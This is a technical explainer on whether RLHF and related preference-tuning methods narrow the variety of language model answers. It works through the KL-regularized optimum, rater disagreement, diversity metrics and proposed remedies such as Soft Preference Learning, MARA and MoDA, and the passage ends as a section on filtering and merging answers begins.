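# Does RLHF narrow language model answers, and can repeated sampling undo it?

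## How preference tuning works and what "narrower" means

A large language model draws the words of its answer from a probability distribution, so the same question can produce a different answer each time. Yet the answers of assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude tend to resemble one another, and on contested questions they often lay out both sides. Many researchers attribute this to the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, especially reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements of which answer is better. One proposed remedy is to ask the same question many times, independently, and look at the whole set of answers. Whether that works depends on how the training changed the distribution and on which distribution one wants to see.

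The effect is easy to produce. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the prompt "Name a random city in the world" at its default settings. The vast majority of answers were Valparaíso, Chile, with or without the user's chat history. They also mention a dataset of stories generated by GPT-4 in which 59% open with "Once upon a time". Valparaíso is a valid answer, but the answers as a set lack variety, which someone who asked only once couldn't notice.

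### Probabilities, sampling and temperature

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and the text produced so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the output distribution for a prompt is the set of probabilities of every possible answer. Nobody can list this distribution in full for answers longer than a few words, so researchers estimate it from independent samples.

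Suppose a model asked to name a city gives Lisbon a probability of 0.5, Nairobi 0.3 and Osaka 0.2, and each name is a single token. Ten samples will include roughly five Lisbons, three Nairobis and two Osakas. If a second model gives Lisbon 0.9, Nairobi 0.1 and Osaka 0, ten samples from it will include roughly nine Lisbons and one Nairobi.

Temperature is the usual control over this spread. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 2 the second model's odds of nine to one for Lisbon shrink to three to one, so Nairobi comes up a quarter of the time. At T = 0.5 the odds grow to 81 to one, and as T approaches zero the probability of the most likely token approaches one. Osaka stays at zero at every temperature. Real models seldom give a sensible token a probability of exactly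 zero, so a high temperature can make unlikely sensible tokens more common, but it does the same for the many senseless tokens with small probabilities.

### The training steps

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that follows "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and then Italy. This complicates any comparison of variety, because the spread in a base model's output includes both different answers and different documents that might contain the question.

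Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) sets the format of the model's answers. The training objective is still next-token prediction, but the model now learns to imitate good answers paired with prompts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the pattern for later work in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, where they turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors to write and compare answers, and used about 13,000 prompts for this first stage.

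The next step is a reward model. For about 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked several outputs from best to worst, and the researchers fitted a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward. The standard form, known as the Bradley-Terry model, turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference:

P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

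If answers A and B have equal rewards, the model predicts that labelers will choose each half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, it predicts that they will choose A in 73% of comparisons. A 60–40 split among labelers corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.41. The reward model can represent how closely people were divided over two answers, but only by scoring one higher than the other.

RLHF proper then uses the reward model as a teacher. InstructGPT wrote answers to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model so that high-scoring answers became more probable. Left alone, this process can wander into odd text that happens to score well, because the reward is only a stand-in for what people want. The objective therefore includes a charge for moving away from the reference model, the model that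 this stage of training started from:

average reward − β × KL(tuned ‖ reference).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum, over all answers, of the tuned probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the tuned probability to the reference probability. If the first city model is the reference and the second is the tuned model, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3), or about 0.42. With β at 0.1, the penalty for giving Lisbon nine tenths of the probability and dropping Osaka is 0.042 units of reward, so the change improves the objective if it raises the average reward by more than that. A larger β keeps the tuned model closer to the reference. The distribution that maximises the objective has an exact formula in terms of the reference probabilities and the reward.

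The training produced answers that people liked far better, which has to be weighed against any loss of variety. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size in 85% of comparisons.

PPO is also cumbersome. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) counts four models that have to sit in memory together: the one in training, the reference, the reward model and a value model that estimates future reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) works from the same kind of comparisons and towards the same objective without a separate reward model. For each pair it minimises

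−ln σ( β ln(p_chosen / ref_chosen) − β ln(p_rejected / ref_rejected) ),

where p is the probability that the model in training gives an answer and ref is the probability the reference model gives it. At the outset the two models agree, both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the chosen answer's probability and halves the rejected one's, the loss at β = 0.1 falls to 0.626. What counts is the shift relative to the reference, and β again sets the exchange rate.

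Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the newest of the standard steps, uses no human preferences. It rewards the model when its final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one or its code passes the tests. These checks are harder to exploit than a learned reward model, and training runs have grown longer. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models removed the KL penalty to let the model explore further. An explanation of narrowing that relies on the penalty may therefore fit the chat models of 2023 better than later reasoning models.

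Recent systems combine all of these methods. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million SFT examples, then about a million preference pairs, then RLVR on some 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1 started with a small round of SFT, followed by large-scale RLVR, a second round of SFT on about 800,000 samples, and a final stage that combined verifiable rewards with preference-based reward models. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models and distilling them into one. Lambert lists nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4. The developers of the leading commercial models do not publish full details of their training.

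In ordinary use, "RLHF" covers most of this pipeline, so a claim about RLHF may not be about preference tuning alone. When people say that RLHF narrows models, they often mean something like GPT-5.5's tendency to pick Valparaíso, but that experiment had no base version of GPT-5.5 to compare with. Banayeeanzade and colleagues leave open how much pretraining, instruction tuning, preference optimization and safety training each contribute. Attributing a loss of variety to preference tuning requires measuring the same model before and after that stage.

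### Measuring variety

Most measures of variety are based on entropy. If a set of answers falls into distinct kinds with shares p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is zero when every answer is the same and grows as the shares even out. Entropy is hard to interpret by itself, so ecologists measuring species diversity take its exponential. For a set of answers, this gives the effective number, which is how many equally common, fully distinct answers would have the same entropy.

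For the first city model, with ten samples split 5/3/2, the entropy is 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.03 and its exponential is 2.80. For the 9/1 split, the entropy is 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.33 and its exponential is 1.38.

| Ten samples | Entropy | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 | 1.00 |
| Split 9/1 | 0.33 | 1.38 |
| Split 5/3/2 | 1.03 | 2.80 |
| All different | 2.30 | 10.00 |

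Counting distinct answers would give the middle rows values of two and three, which makes the sets look more similar than they are. The effective number accounts for how rarely the second city appears in the 9/1 set.

Whether 2.80 is a lot depends on how many valid answers the question has. Banayeeanzade and colleagues exclude invalid answers, then divide the effective number by the count of valid ones. For a question with three good answers, 2.80 becomes 0.93, close to the maximum of 1. For "name a random US state", which has 50, it becomes 0.056. They treat all valid answers as equally desirable, which is reasonable for states and random digits but much less so for essays.

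When answers are paragraphs rather than city names, researchers can't easily sort them into kinds, so they need a way to measure how similar two texts are. Word overlap takes the least computation. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) drew five answers to each question and reduced each answer to its set of word stems. For each pair of answers, they divided the number of stems the two share by the number that appear in either. Two answers with 20 shared stems out of 50 score 0.4, and the average over all pairs is the self-similarity of the set. This method compares wording and can miss meaning. "The tax will cut jobs" and "the tax will not cut jobs" score as nearly identical, while two paraphrases of the same argument can score as very different.

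An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained network assigns to a text, with the aim of placing texts with similar content near each other. The average distance between the embeddings of different answers can therefore serve as a measure of semantic diversity. However, Friedman and Dieng (2022) point out in *The Vendi Score* that average dissimilarity rises more slowly as variety grows. For equally common and wholly different answers, the average is 0.5 with two answers, 0.75 with four and 0.875 with eight.

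Their Vendi score extends the effective number to answers that are partly similar. It starts from a table of the similarity between every pair of samples, from 0 to 1. Dividing the table by the number of samples gives a matrix whose eigenvalues are never negative and add up to one, and the score is the exponential of their entropy. When answers are either identical or wholly different, the eigenvalues equal each answer's share of the samples, and the 5/3/2 split again gives 2.80. The score is lower when different answers partly resemble each other. For example, ten samples split evenly between two answers with a similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25, and count as 1.75 answers instead of two. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), a taxonomy, places the Vendi score in a family of measures, most of which can be read as effective numbers.

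These figures mean little unless the reader knows what the similarity function compares. Ten essays on rent control may use quite different words, make three distinct arguments and reach one conclusion, and a researcher can report the variety of words, arguments or conclusions as the diversity of the set. Diversity also doesn't guarantee quality. Ten kinds of gibberish would do very well on Friedman and Dieng's score, so they advise using it alongside a quality measure.

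### Three claims in one complaint

People who find assistant answers bland sometimes describe them as hedged and committee-style. The phrase runs together three claims that call for different evidence.

One claim is that samples resemble each other, which concerns the output distribution and takes more than one answer to check. Another is that each answer covers several views, which a reader can check from one answer. The last is that answers express doubt, either by including a statement that the evidence is thin or by not committing to a position. Ouyang and colleagues described something similar when they listed "long hedging answers to simple questions" among InstructGPT's mistakes.

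Any of the three can hold without the others. For example, a model might be asked ten times whether cities should ban cars from their centres. If all ten answers say yes, firmly and for the same reason, they are alike but neither two-sided nor doubtful, as in the Valparaíso case. If each answer sets out both positions, the ten may still differ a good deal in the arguments they include. The model could also say "probably yes, though I'm not certain" half the time and "probably no" with the same caution the other half. Each answer would then express doubt but give only one view, and the set would be evenly split.

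The claims can also be true at the same time. Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 label answers to controversial yes-or-no questions as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Llama 2 Chat, a tuned model, mostly gave "both" answers and did so consistently across samples, while its base model mostly picked a side. A both-sides answer is different from a doubtful one, though, because the statement that economists disagree can be made with complete assurance.

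Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, supply terms for the two ways in which a model can carry more than one view. A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to some population if it gives each answer as often as that population does. If 60% of people favour a policy, 30% oppose it and 10% want a compromise, about 60 of 100 samples should favour it. A model is Overton-pluralistic if its response contains every reasonable answer to the question. The name comes from the Overton window, the political scientists' term for the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable at a given time. (They also define steerable pluralism, the ability to take on a requested perspective.)

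A model that always returns the same complete survey of opinion is perfectly Overton-pluralistic, but its effective number of answers is 1. Whether it seems broad or collapsed depends on whether we look only at the range of opinion within single answers or only at the variety across samples.

Both ideals have drawbacks. Under Overton pluralism, someone has to decide which answers count as reasonable, and a range that is too wide produces false balance. Distributional pluralism requires a target population, and it is far from clear who that would be for a general-purpose assistant. It also doesn't require maximum variety. If 95% of people give one answer and 5% give another, a model that matches them has an effective number of answers of only about 1.22, and a model that split evenly would misrepresent them.

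Some developers aim for the both-sides answer. Sorensen and colleagues suggest drawing several samples from a model and training it to synthesize them, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes using RLHF to teach a single small model to cover multiple perspectives directly. Sorensen and colleagues also note that ordinary RLHF may unintentionally push models toward such answers, to the extent that users like them.

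### Which distribution would sampling recover?

The hope behind repeated sampling is that it will reveal "the underlying reasoning distribution". The phrase has at least three readings.

"Narrower" can mean narrower than the base model's distribution of answers before tuning. The question is then what range of answers the base model produced, and whether the tuned model retains enough of that range for repeated sampling to recover it. The natural test is to give the base and tuned versions of one model the same prompts, but some of the base model's outputs are not answers at all, which makes the comparison difficult.

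"Narrower" can also refer to the tuned model's own spread of reasoning paths. Reasoning models write out a chain of steps before they answer, and ten samples may contain ten different derivations that all arrive at 42. The effective number of answers is then 1, while the number of paths is 10. Independent samples estimate this spread directly because they are drawn from the tuned model's own distribution. Majority voting, which keeps the most frequent final answer, already uses this spread, and Lambert notes its use with DeepSeek R1 and Phi-4.

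It can also mean the spread of views among people. That spread lies outside the model, so checking whether samples match it requires surveys or similar data. There is no obvious reason to expect either the base model or the tuned one to match it. A base model learns from whoever wrote its training text, and Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers.

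"Reasoning directions" is not an established technical term, though it suggests a fixed set of routes inside the model. Researchers can count distinct final answers, stances or written derivations, and samples can provide evidence about a claim about directions only if it is restated in terms of one of these.

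## The case that preference tuning narrows answers by design

Several groups of researchers argue that RLHF would narrow a model's answers even without a fault such as a poor reward model or a training run that went wrong. Exactly one distribution maximises the RLHF objective, and in common settings that distribution gives nearly all its probability to a few answers. If they are right, a model that keeps naming Valparaíso may be close to the best solution of its training objective.

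### The distribution that RLHF aims for

Write p(y) for the tuned model's probability of an answer y, ref(y) for the reference model's, and r(y) for the reward. The objective, average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference, is then

Σ p(y) [ r(y) − β ln( p(y) / ref(y) ) ].

Taking −β outside the sum and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

−β Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / ( ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) ) ).

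The values ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) don't add up to one, so they aren't yet probabilities. Call their sum Z and divide by it:

p*(y) = ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

In terms of p*, the objective is

β ln Z − β × KL(p ‖ p*).

The first term doesn't depend on the tuned model. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when p and p* are the same distribution. The optimum is therefore p*, which is each answer's reference probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled to sum to 1. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, set out this already known derivation and conclude that RLHF amounts to matching a target distribution. The shape of p* therefore indicates whether RLHF preserves variety.

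Suppose the reference model names Lisbon, Nairobi and Osaka with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward model gives them rewards of 0.2, 0.1 and 0. At β = 0.1 the multipliers are e² (about 7.4), e (about 2.7) and 1, and the optimum is 78% Lisbon, 17% Nairobi and 4% Osaka. At β = 0.01 Lisbon gets more than 99.99%. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so a published value of β means little unless we also know the scale of the rewards.

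Essays almost never repeat word for word, so for longer answers it makes more sense to apply the formula to kinds of answer than to exact texts. If all essays in favour of rent control have the same reward, the formula multiplies their combined reference probability by a single factor. The optimum can then overwhelmingly favour one conclusion while the essays that reach it remain as varied in wording as before.

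### From a small majority to near-unanimity

The rewards in RLHF come from human comparisons, and this is where disagreement enters. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out what happens when a share q of raters prefers answer A to answer B. A reward model that fits the comparisons perfectly sets the gap between the two rewards at ln(q / (1 − q)). Putting that gap into the optimum gives

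odds of A over B = reference odds × ( q / (1 − q) )^(1/β).

Preference tuning raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. If answers A and B are equally likely before tuning and raters prefer A 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5. With β = 0.1, they become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to one, so A gets about 98% of the probability. Slocum and colleagues use the example of an 80/20 split, and the same calculation then gives A 99.9999%. They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1.

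| Raters who prefer A | A's probability at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

In the 60/40 case at β = 0.1, the effective number of answers falls from 2 to 1.09. Ten independent samples would have only about a 16% chance of including the minority's answer.

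With more than two options, the optimum raises each option's share of first choices to the power 1/β, provided the raters' preferences fit a standard ranking model. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and three other policies get 20%, 15% and 10%. If the reference model gave all four equal probability, the optimum at β = 0.1 would give the higher minimum wage more than 99.99%, whereas a distributionally pluralistic model would give it 55%.

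Concentration isn't always a loss, though. Raters in the preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used for their chat experiments disagree 37% of the time, and much of this may be carelessness or chance. If 60% of raters pick the correct answer and the rest misread the question, amplification works like a majority vote and removes the mistakes. But the reward model receives the same 60/40 split when the minority has a real reason for its choice, or when raters barely care which of two synonyms a sentence uses, so the formula treats all three cases alike.

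GX-Chen and colleagues point out more generally that when the reference model gives two answers equal probability, their odds at the optimum are e^(reward difference/β). At β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Reward models give continuous scores that seldom tie, so at such low values of β the optimum is in effect one answer, or one narrow group of answers, however good the runner-up is. In a 2026 summary of their work, they describe collapse as the result of optimising the objective correctly.

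### Why rare good answers stay rare

Rewards do tie in RLVR, where every correct answer typically gets 1 and every wrong one 0. Two correct answers then get the same multiplier, so the ratio of their probabilities stays exactly as it was in the reference model, at any value of β.

Suppose the reference model gives a common correct solution to a problem 30% of the time, a rare correct solution 2% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. If training removes the wrong answers, the common solution rises to about 94% and the rare one to about 6%. The rare solution is three times as likely as before, but still only one fifteenth as likely as the common one, and lowering β doesn't change that ratio. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse because they call a distribution "multimodal" only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. The other standard in use compares the tuned model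 with the model before tuning, and by that standard the objective removes wrong answers and keeps the proportions of the correct ones the same. Their result for tied rewards therefore shows that the objective fails to widen the distribution of good answers, which is a weaker claim than that training narrows it.

When two answers differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which is more likely at the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues simulate a common answer with a reward of 0.75 and one about seven times rarer with a reward of 1. The two are equally likely at the optimum only when β is about 0.13. The common answer is more likely at higher values of β, and the higher-reward answer at lower ones. A developer would have to set β near 0.13 to keep both, and the right value differs between pairs of answers.

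### Why forward KL need not help

A popular suggestion is to swap the two distributions in the KL penalty. The usual penalty, KL(p ‖ ref), averages over the tuned model's answers. The forward version, KL(ref ‖ p), averages over the reference model's answers and becomes infinite if the tuned model gives any of them zero probability. Textbooks therefore call the first "mode seeking" and the second "mass covering".

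GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this intuition comes from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. A single bell curve can't match a target with two peaks, so it has to settle on one peak or spread itself across both, and the direction of the divergence determines which. A language model is flexible enough to fit both peaks, so the target matters more than the direction. With a forward penalty the target changes to

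p*(y) = β · ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a constant, slightly above the highest reward at low β, that makes the probabilities add up to one. Answers with equal rewards have equal denominators and so keep their old ratio, as before. Answers with unequal rewards still separate, if less violently. For two equally likely answers with rewards of 1 and 0.9, at β = 0.01, the forward penalty gives the better one about 95%, while the usual penalty gives it over 99.99%. An infinite charge for dropping an answer completely doesn't prevent the model from making it very rare. In the version for the 2026 ICLR conference, GX-Chen and colleagues say that under common settings both penalties tend to put the mass on a single high-reward region.

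### Collapse with no penalty at all

All of this assumes a KL penalty, which many developers of reasoning models have dropped. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue that the other part of the objective, the average reward, causes collapse by itself. They examine the path that training takes rather than the optimum.

They reduce the problem to a model that chooses among a fixed list of outcomes. Each outcome has an adjustable score, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. When training follows the gradient of the average reward, the score of outcome i changes at the rate

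p(i) × ( r(i) − average reward ).

The factor p(i) appears because the model learns about an outcome only as often as it produces it. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and wrong answers make up the remaining 0.4. The average reward is 0.6, so both correct answers are 0.4 above it, but the first one's score rises at a rate of 0.16 and the second one's at 0.08. This makes the first answer even more likely relative to the second, so its later updates are also larger relative to the second's. With a KL penalty, the optimum would keep the ratio at two to one.

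Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable and say that their equation holds whatever the KL regularization, but their proof covers only an objective with no KL term. Adding a KL penalty changes the objective and gives it the stable optimum derived above. Even without the penalty, their equation doesn't always lead to collapse. If every possible answer has the same reward, no answer is above average, so the scores don't move. The scores of two equally good answers drift apart only while the model still gives some worse ones, and the drift slows as those disappear. A training run of ordinary length might therefore end with the model still giving both.

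Their experiments do show strong concentration in runs that included regularization. In one, a program moved across a grid with two equally rewarded end points, one reached by 35 paths and the other by 7. They trained it with an entropy bonus and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that samples a group of attempts and rewards each relative to the group's average. The program found both end points early in training, but by the end it almost always went to the one with 35 paths.

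They propose a fix, inverse probability scaling, which divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. This cancels the factor p(i), so the probabilities settle in proportion to the rewards. They tested it on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which several hypotheses fit the observations and the full list of valid ones is known. After training with ordinary GRPO, samples from a 4-billion-parameter model covered 16% of the valid hypotheses about cause and effect, 32% of the valid 3D structures and 9.5% of the valid logical expressions. With the scaling, they covered 44%, 90% and 61%. They don't report coverage for the untrained model, so we can't tell from this comparison how much variety GRPO removed.

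The method has to count how often each outcome occurs within a group of samples, and the results depend heavily on that estimate. On the cause-and-effect task, coverage was about 18% with groups of four and 44% with groups of 16, the best setting. The method also doesn't work with algorithms that learn a separate value model, such as the version of PPO used for InstructGPT. Using it on essays would require first deciding which ones count as the same outcome. Making probability proportional to reward is also an odd goal if bad answers still get some reward. With two good answers that have rewards of 1 and ten poor ones that have rewards of 0.2, the model would give poor answers half the time.

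### Raters who prefer familiar text

Tied answers keep their old ratio only if the tie is exact, and human ratings may tilt it in a consistent direction. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour familiar text. They draw on psychological findings that people come to like what they have often encountered, and that they take easily processed statements to be truer and better. They call this typicality bias and express it as

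r(y) = true quality(y) + α ln ref(y) + noise,

using a base model's probability for a text as a stand-in for how typical it is. Substituting this into the optimum gives

p*(y) ∝ ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · e^(true quality(y)/β).

If α is above zero, tuning raises the reference probability to a power greater than one. Among equally good answers, this works like lowering the temperature, so common answers become more likely and rare ones less likely. Unlike in RLVR, the tuned model therefore becomes narrower than its reference even among these answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that this effect would remain even with a perfect reward model and perfect optimisation, because it comes from the data.

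The researchers measured the bias with HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the answer that a base model found more probable also had the higher helpfulness rating. The fitted α, which measures the size of this effect, was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. These figures make an effect of zero very unlikely.

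At β = 0.1, an α of 0.57 means a power of 6.7. For one-word answers, this would shift our three equally good cities from 50%, 30% and 20% to about 97%, 3% and 0.2%. However, Zhang and colleagues fitted α to likelihoods per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. For an answer of 200 tokens, a bias of 0.57 per unit of average log-likelihood is 200 times weaker per unit of total log-likelihood, so the power is about 1.03. The measurement is therefore much stronger evidence that the bias exists than that it narrows long answers by any particular amount.

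It is also unclear how much of α is bias. Two answers can be equally correct when one is clearer or better organised, and clear prose may well be more predictable to a base model. In that case some of what Zhang and colleagues count as a taste for the typical is a taste for good writing. (Their proposed remedy is a way of prompting, and leaves the training alone.)

### When a compromise wins

These arguments explain why one answer might come to dominate, but not why that answer would present both sides. That depends on how raters feel about compromise, as a small made-up example shows.

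Suppose two equally large camps disagree about a policy. Each rates an answer that takes its own side 1 and an answer that takes the other side 0. The model can argue for the policy, argue against it or present both sides, and the reference model gives each option the same probability. Each one-sided answer therefore averages 0.5 across the camps. The table shows the optimum at β = 0.1 if everyone rates the both-sides answer 0.7, and if everyone rates it 0.4.

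| Rating of the both-sides answer | For | Against | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 11% | 11% | 79% |
| 0.4 | 42% | 42% | 16% |

In the first case, the both-sides answer is no rater's favourite, but it has the highest average rating and gets 79% of the probability. In the second case, with the same objective and the same β, it gets only 16%. At β = 0.01, it would get over 99.99% in the first case and almost nothing in the second. The one-sided answers split the rest evenly only because the camps are exactly equal. If 51% of raters were in favour and 49% against, with a both-sides rating of 0.4 and β = 0.01, the answer in favour would get about 88%. The objective therefore concentrates probability on the answer or answers with the highest average rating, and whether these include the both-sides answer depends on the raters.

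The example assumes that people give numerical ratings, but RLHF usually collects comparisons, which can hide how strongly people feel. If every rater consistently ranks their own side first, the both-sides answer second and the other side last, all three pairings end 50–50. The reward model then gives all three answers the same reward, and the both-sides answer keeps its one-third share whether people find it nearly ideal or barely tolerable. Comparisons raise that share only if strength of feeling affects people's choices, for instance if they sometimes pick the answer they like less when the difference seems small. Written instructions to reward balance would favor the both-sides answer more directly.

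### Changing the objective

If the objective causes the narrowing, changing the objective should reduce it. Slocum and colleagues start from the fact that the KL penalty does two jobs. It is equal to the cross-entropy between the tuned model and the reference, which is high when the tuned model gives answers the reference finds improbable, minus the tuned model's own entropy. Ordinary RLHF gives both parts the weight β. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, keeps β for the cross-entropy and gives the entropy a separate weight λ. For two answers the optimum becomes

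p*(y) ∝ ref(y)^(β/λ) · q(y)^(1/λ),

where q(y) is the share of raters who prefer y. Setting λ equal to β gives ordinary RLHF again. With λ = 1 the raters' shares are no longer amplified, so a 60/40 preference gives 60/40 answers if the reference treats the two alike.

A high λ also weakens the reference model's protection against nonsense. With β = 0.1 and λ = 1, the reference probabilities are raised to the power 0.1, so a string of nonsense that the reference model considers 10²⁰ times less likely than a sentence becomes only 100 times less likely before the reward is applied. The reward then has to keep such strings out. Slocum and colleagues found that quality declined at high values of λ and that a middle setting gave the best results.

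Compared with ordinary DPO, Soft Preference Learning acts like a temperature applied to whole answers instead of single tokens. Raising the usual token temperature makes a bad token more likely at every step, and one bad token can ruin the rest of a text. In 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, the DPO model kept reusing the same name, gender and family relationship. At a token temperature of 1.4, the stories varied more but contained many non-words, while Soft Preference Learning gave a similar increase in variety with much less damage. Across nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure, Soft Preference Learning had a better trade-off between the two than DPO with temperature in all nine, and it beat every sampling method tested in six.

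The extra variety also helped with hard mathematics problems, where one correct attempt among many is enough. On the hardest grade-school problems, with 128 attempts each, Soft Preference Learning was 10% ahead of standard DPO, and it matched DPO's result with 84 attempts. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems. Developers also have to set λ during training, so users can't adjust it for each question as they can with temperature.

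GX-Chen and colleagues leave the penalty alone and change the rewards. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), looks at all the sampled answers above some quality threshold and picks the one that the reference model considers most likely, the anchor. Every other answer above the threshold then gets the reward

r(anchor) + β ( ln ref(anchor) − ln ref(y) ).

The bonus exactly cancels the effect of the answer's lower reference probability. In the problem with a common and a rare correct solution, at β = 0.1, the rare one would get an extra reward of 0.1 × ln 15, or about 0.27, and the two would be equally likely at the optimum. Answers below the threshold keep their old rewards.

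They first tried MARA on a 3-billion-parameter model trained to produce either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for any valid answer. Under ordinary training, every run but one ended up producing only one number. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often and gave valid answers just as reliably. The results for open-ended chat are less clear. A small chat model gave 3.88 distinct kinds of answer on average after training with a standard algorithm, 4.14 with MARA, and 4.62 with MARA and a forward penalty, with standard errors of about 0.25. Both MARA versions also did better on a second reward model not used in training. But the average distance between embeddings was no higher than with standard training, and it was lower for all the trained models than for the untrained one, at 0.220.

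One possible reason is that MARA equalises the probabilities of individual texts, so an argument that a model can phrase in a thousand ways gets 100 times the total probability of an argument it can phrase in ten. The method also ignores differences in quality above the threshold, so somebody has to decide what is good enough.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a third approach, which varies the prompt instead of widening the distribution of answers to a single prompt. The method, mode-conditioned diversity alignment (MoDA), adds a line such as "You are role 3" to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. During training, six numbered roles answer the same question. Each answer earns a reward for quality. If its quality passes a threshold based on what the original model could do, it also earns a reward for its distance from the most similar of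 the other five answers. Without a role, the model answers in its standard way. Each role may still give a narrow range of answers, as long as the roles differ from one another.

The untrained Qwen3-8B named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times it was asked for a well-received book, while the trained model's six roles named six different books. On a set of open-ended questions, the effective number of answers rose from 1.83 to 4.40, compared with 2.86 for the best competing training method. Average accuracy on seven general benchmarks, measured without roles, rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. Part of the gain in variety is expected, because the training rewarded distance between embeddings and the score also uses embeddings. The rise was smaller, from 0.400 to 0.472, when measured with a separate classifier trained to judge whether two answers differ in content.

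MoDA also had drawbacks. When the task was to propose a future research paper, it barely increased variety and slightly lowered quality. When the model could reason before answering, the effective number on a creative benchmark rose from 2.67 to 7.63, but the quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39. The quality threshold matters, since a version trained for diversity alone lost almost all its accuracy when it used the roles. Answers from six roles are also answers to six different prompts, so they don't show how much the model's answers would vary if the plain question were sampled repeatedly.

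### Does training reach the optimum?

The main objection to this argument is that real training stops short of the optimum. The formulas describe perfect optimisation, in which each prompt's distribution can be adjusted independently. A real run has a limited number of steps and prompts, and an update for one prompt changes the answers to others. A model that has moved only partway towards p* may keep much of the variety that p* lacks. GX-Chen and colleagues accept that their theory mainly describes the final solution, and present their experiments as a test of whether a more varied target helps even if training stops early.

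Their chat results give the objection some support. Ordinary training took the number of distinct kinds of answer from 4.01 to 3.88, a change well within the margin of error, and reduced the distance between embeddings by about an eighth. This loss is modest, and it leaves the model far from the single-answer optimum that the formula gives for continuous rewards and a low β.

Slocum and colleagues trained models on the same preference data, changing only the weight on entropy, and variety rose with that weight. This is good evidence that the terms of the objective matter when a model moves as far from its reference model as it does in real training. It doesn't show how much of the difference between a base model and a finished assistant comes from the objective, because the formula takes the reference model as given, and that model already lacks any variety that SFT removed.

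Imperfect training can also make answers narrower than the objective requires. In the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, every valid answer had the same reward, so at the optimum the two numbers would have kept their original ratio. But nearly all the ordinary runs lost one number entirely. Most of these kept only 1, which the untrained model produced more often, while the others kept only 2, which the optimum can't explain. This narrowing is broadly what we would expect from the feedback loop that Sinha and colleagues describe.

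## The case that tuning filters and merges answers rather than losing them

Lake and colleagues argue that little is lost when tuning reduces variety, because most of the missing answers weren't worth having. They say tuning removes irrelevant and unhelpful answers and combines the content of several good ones into a single longer answer. On their account, samples from the tuned model look alike because each contains most of the useful content.

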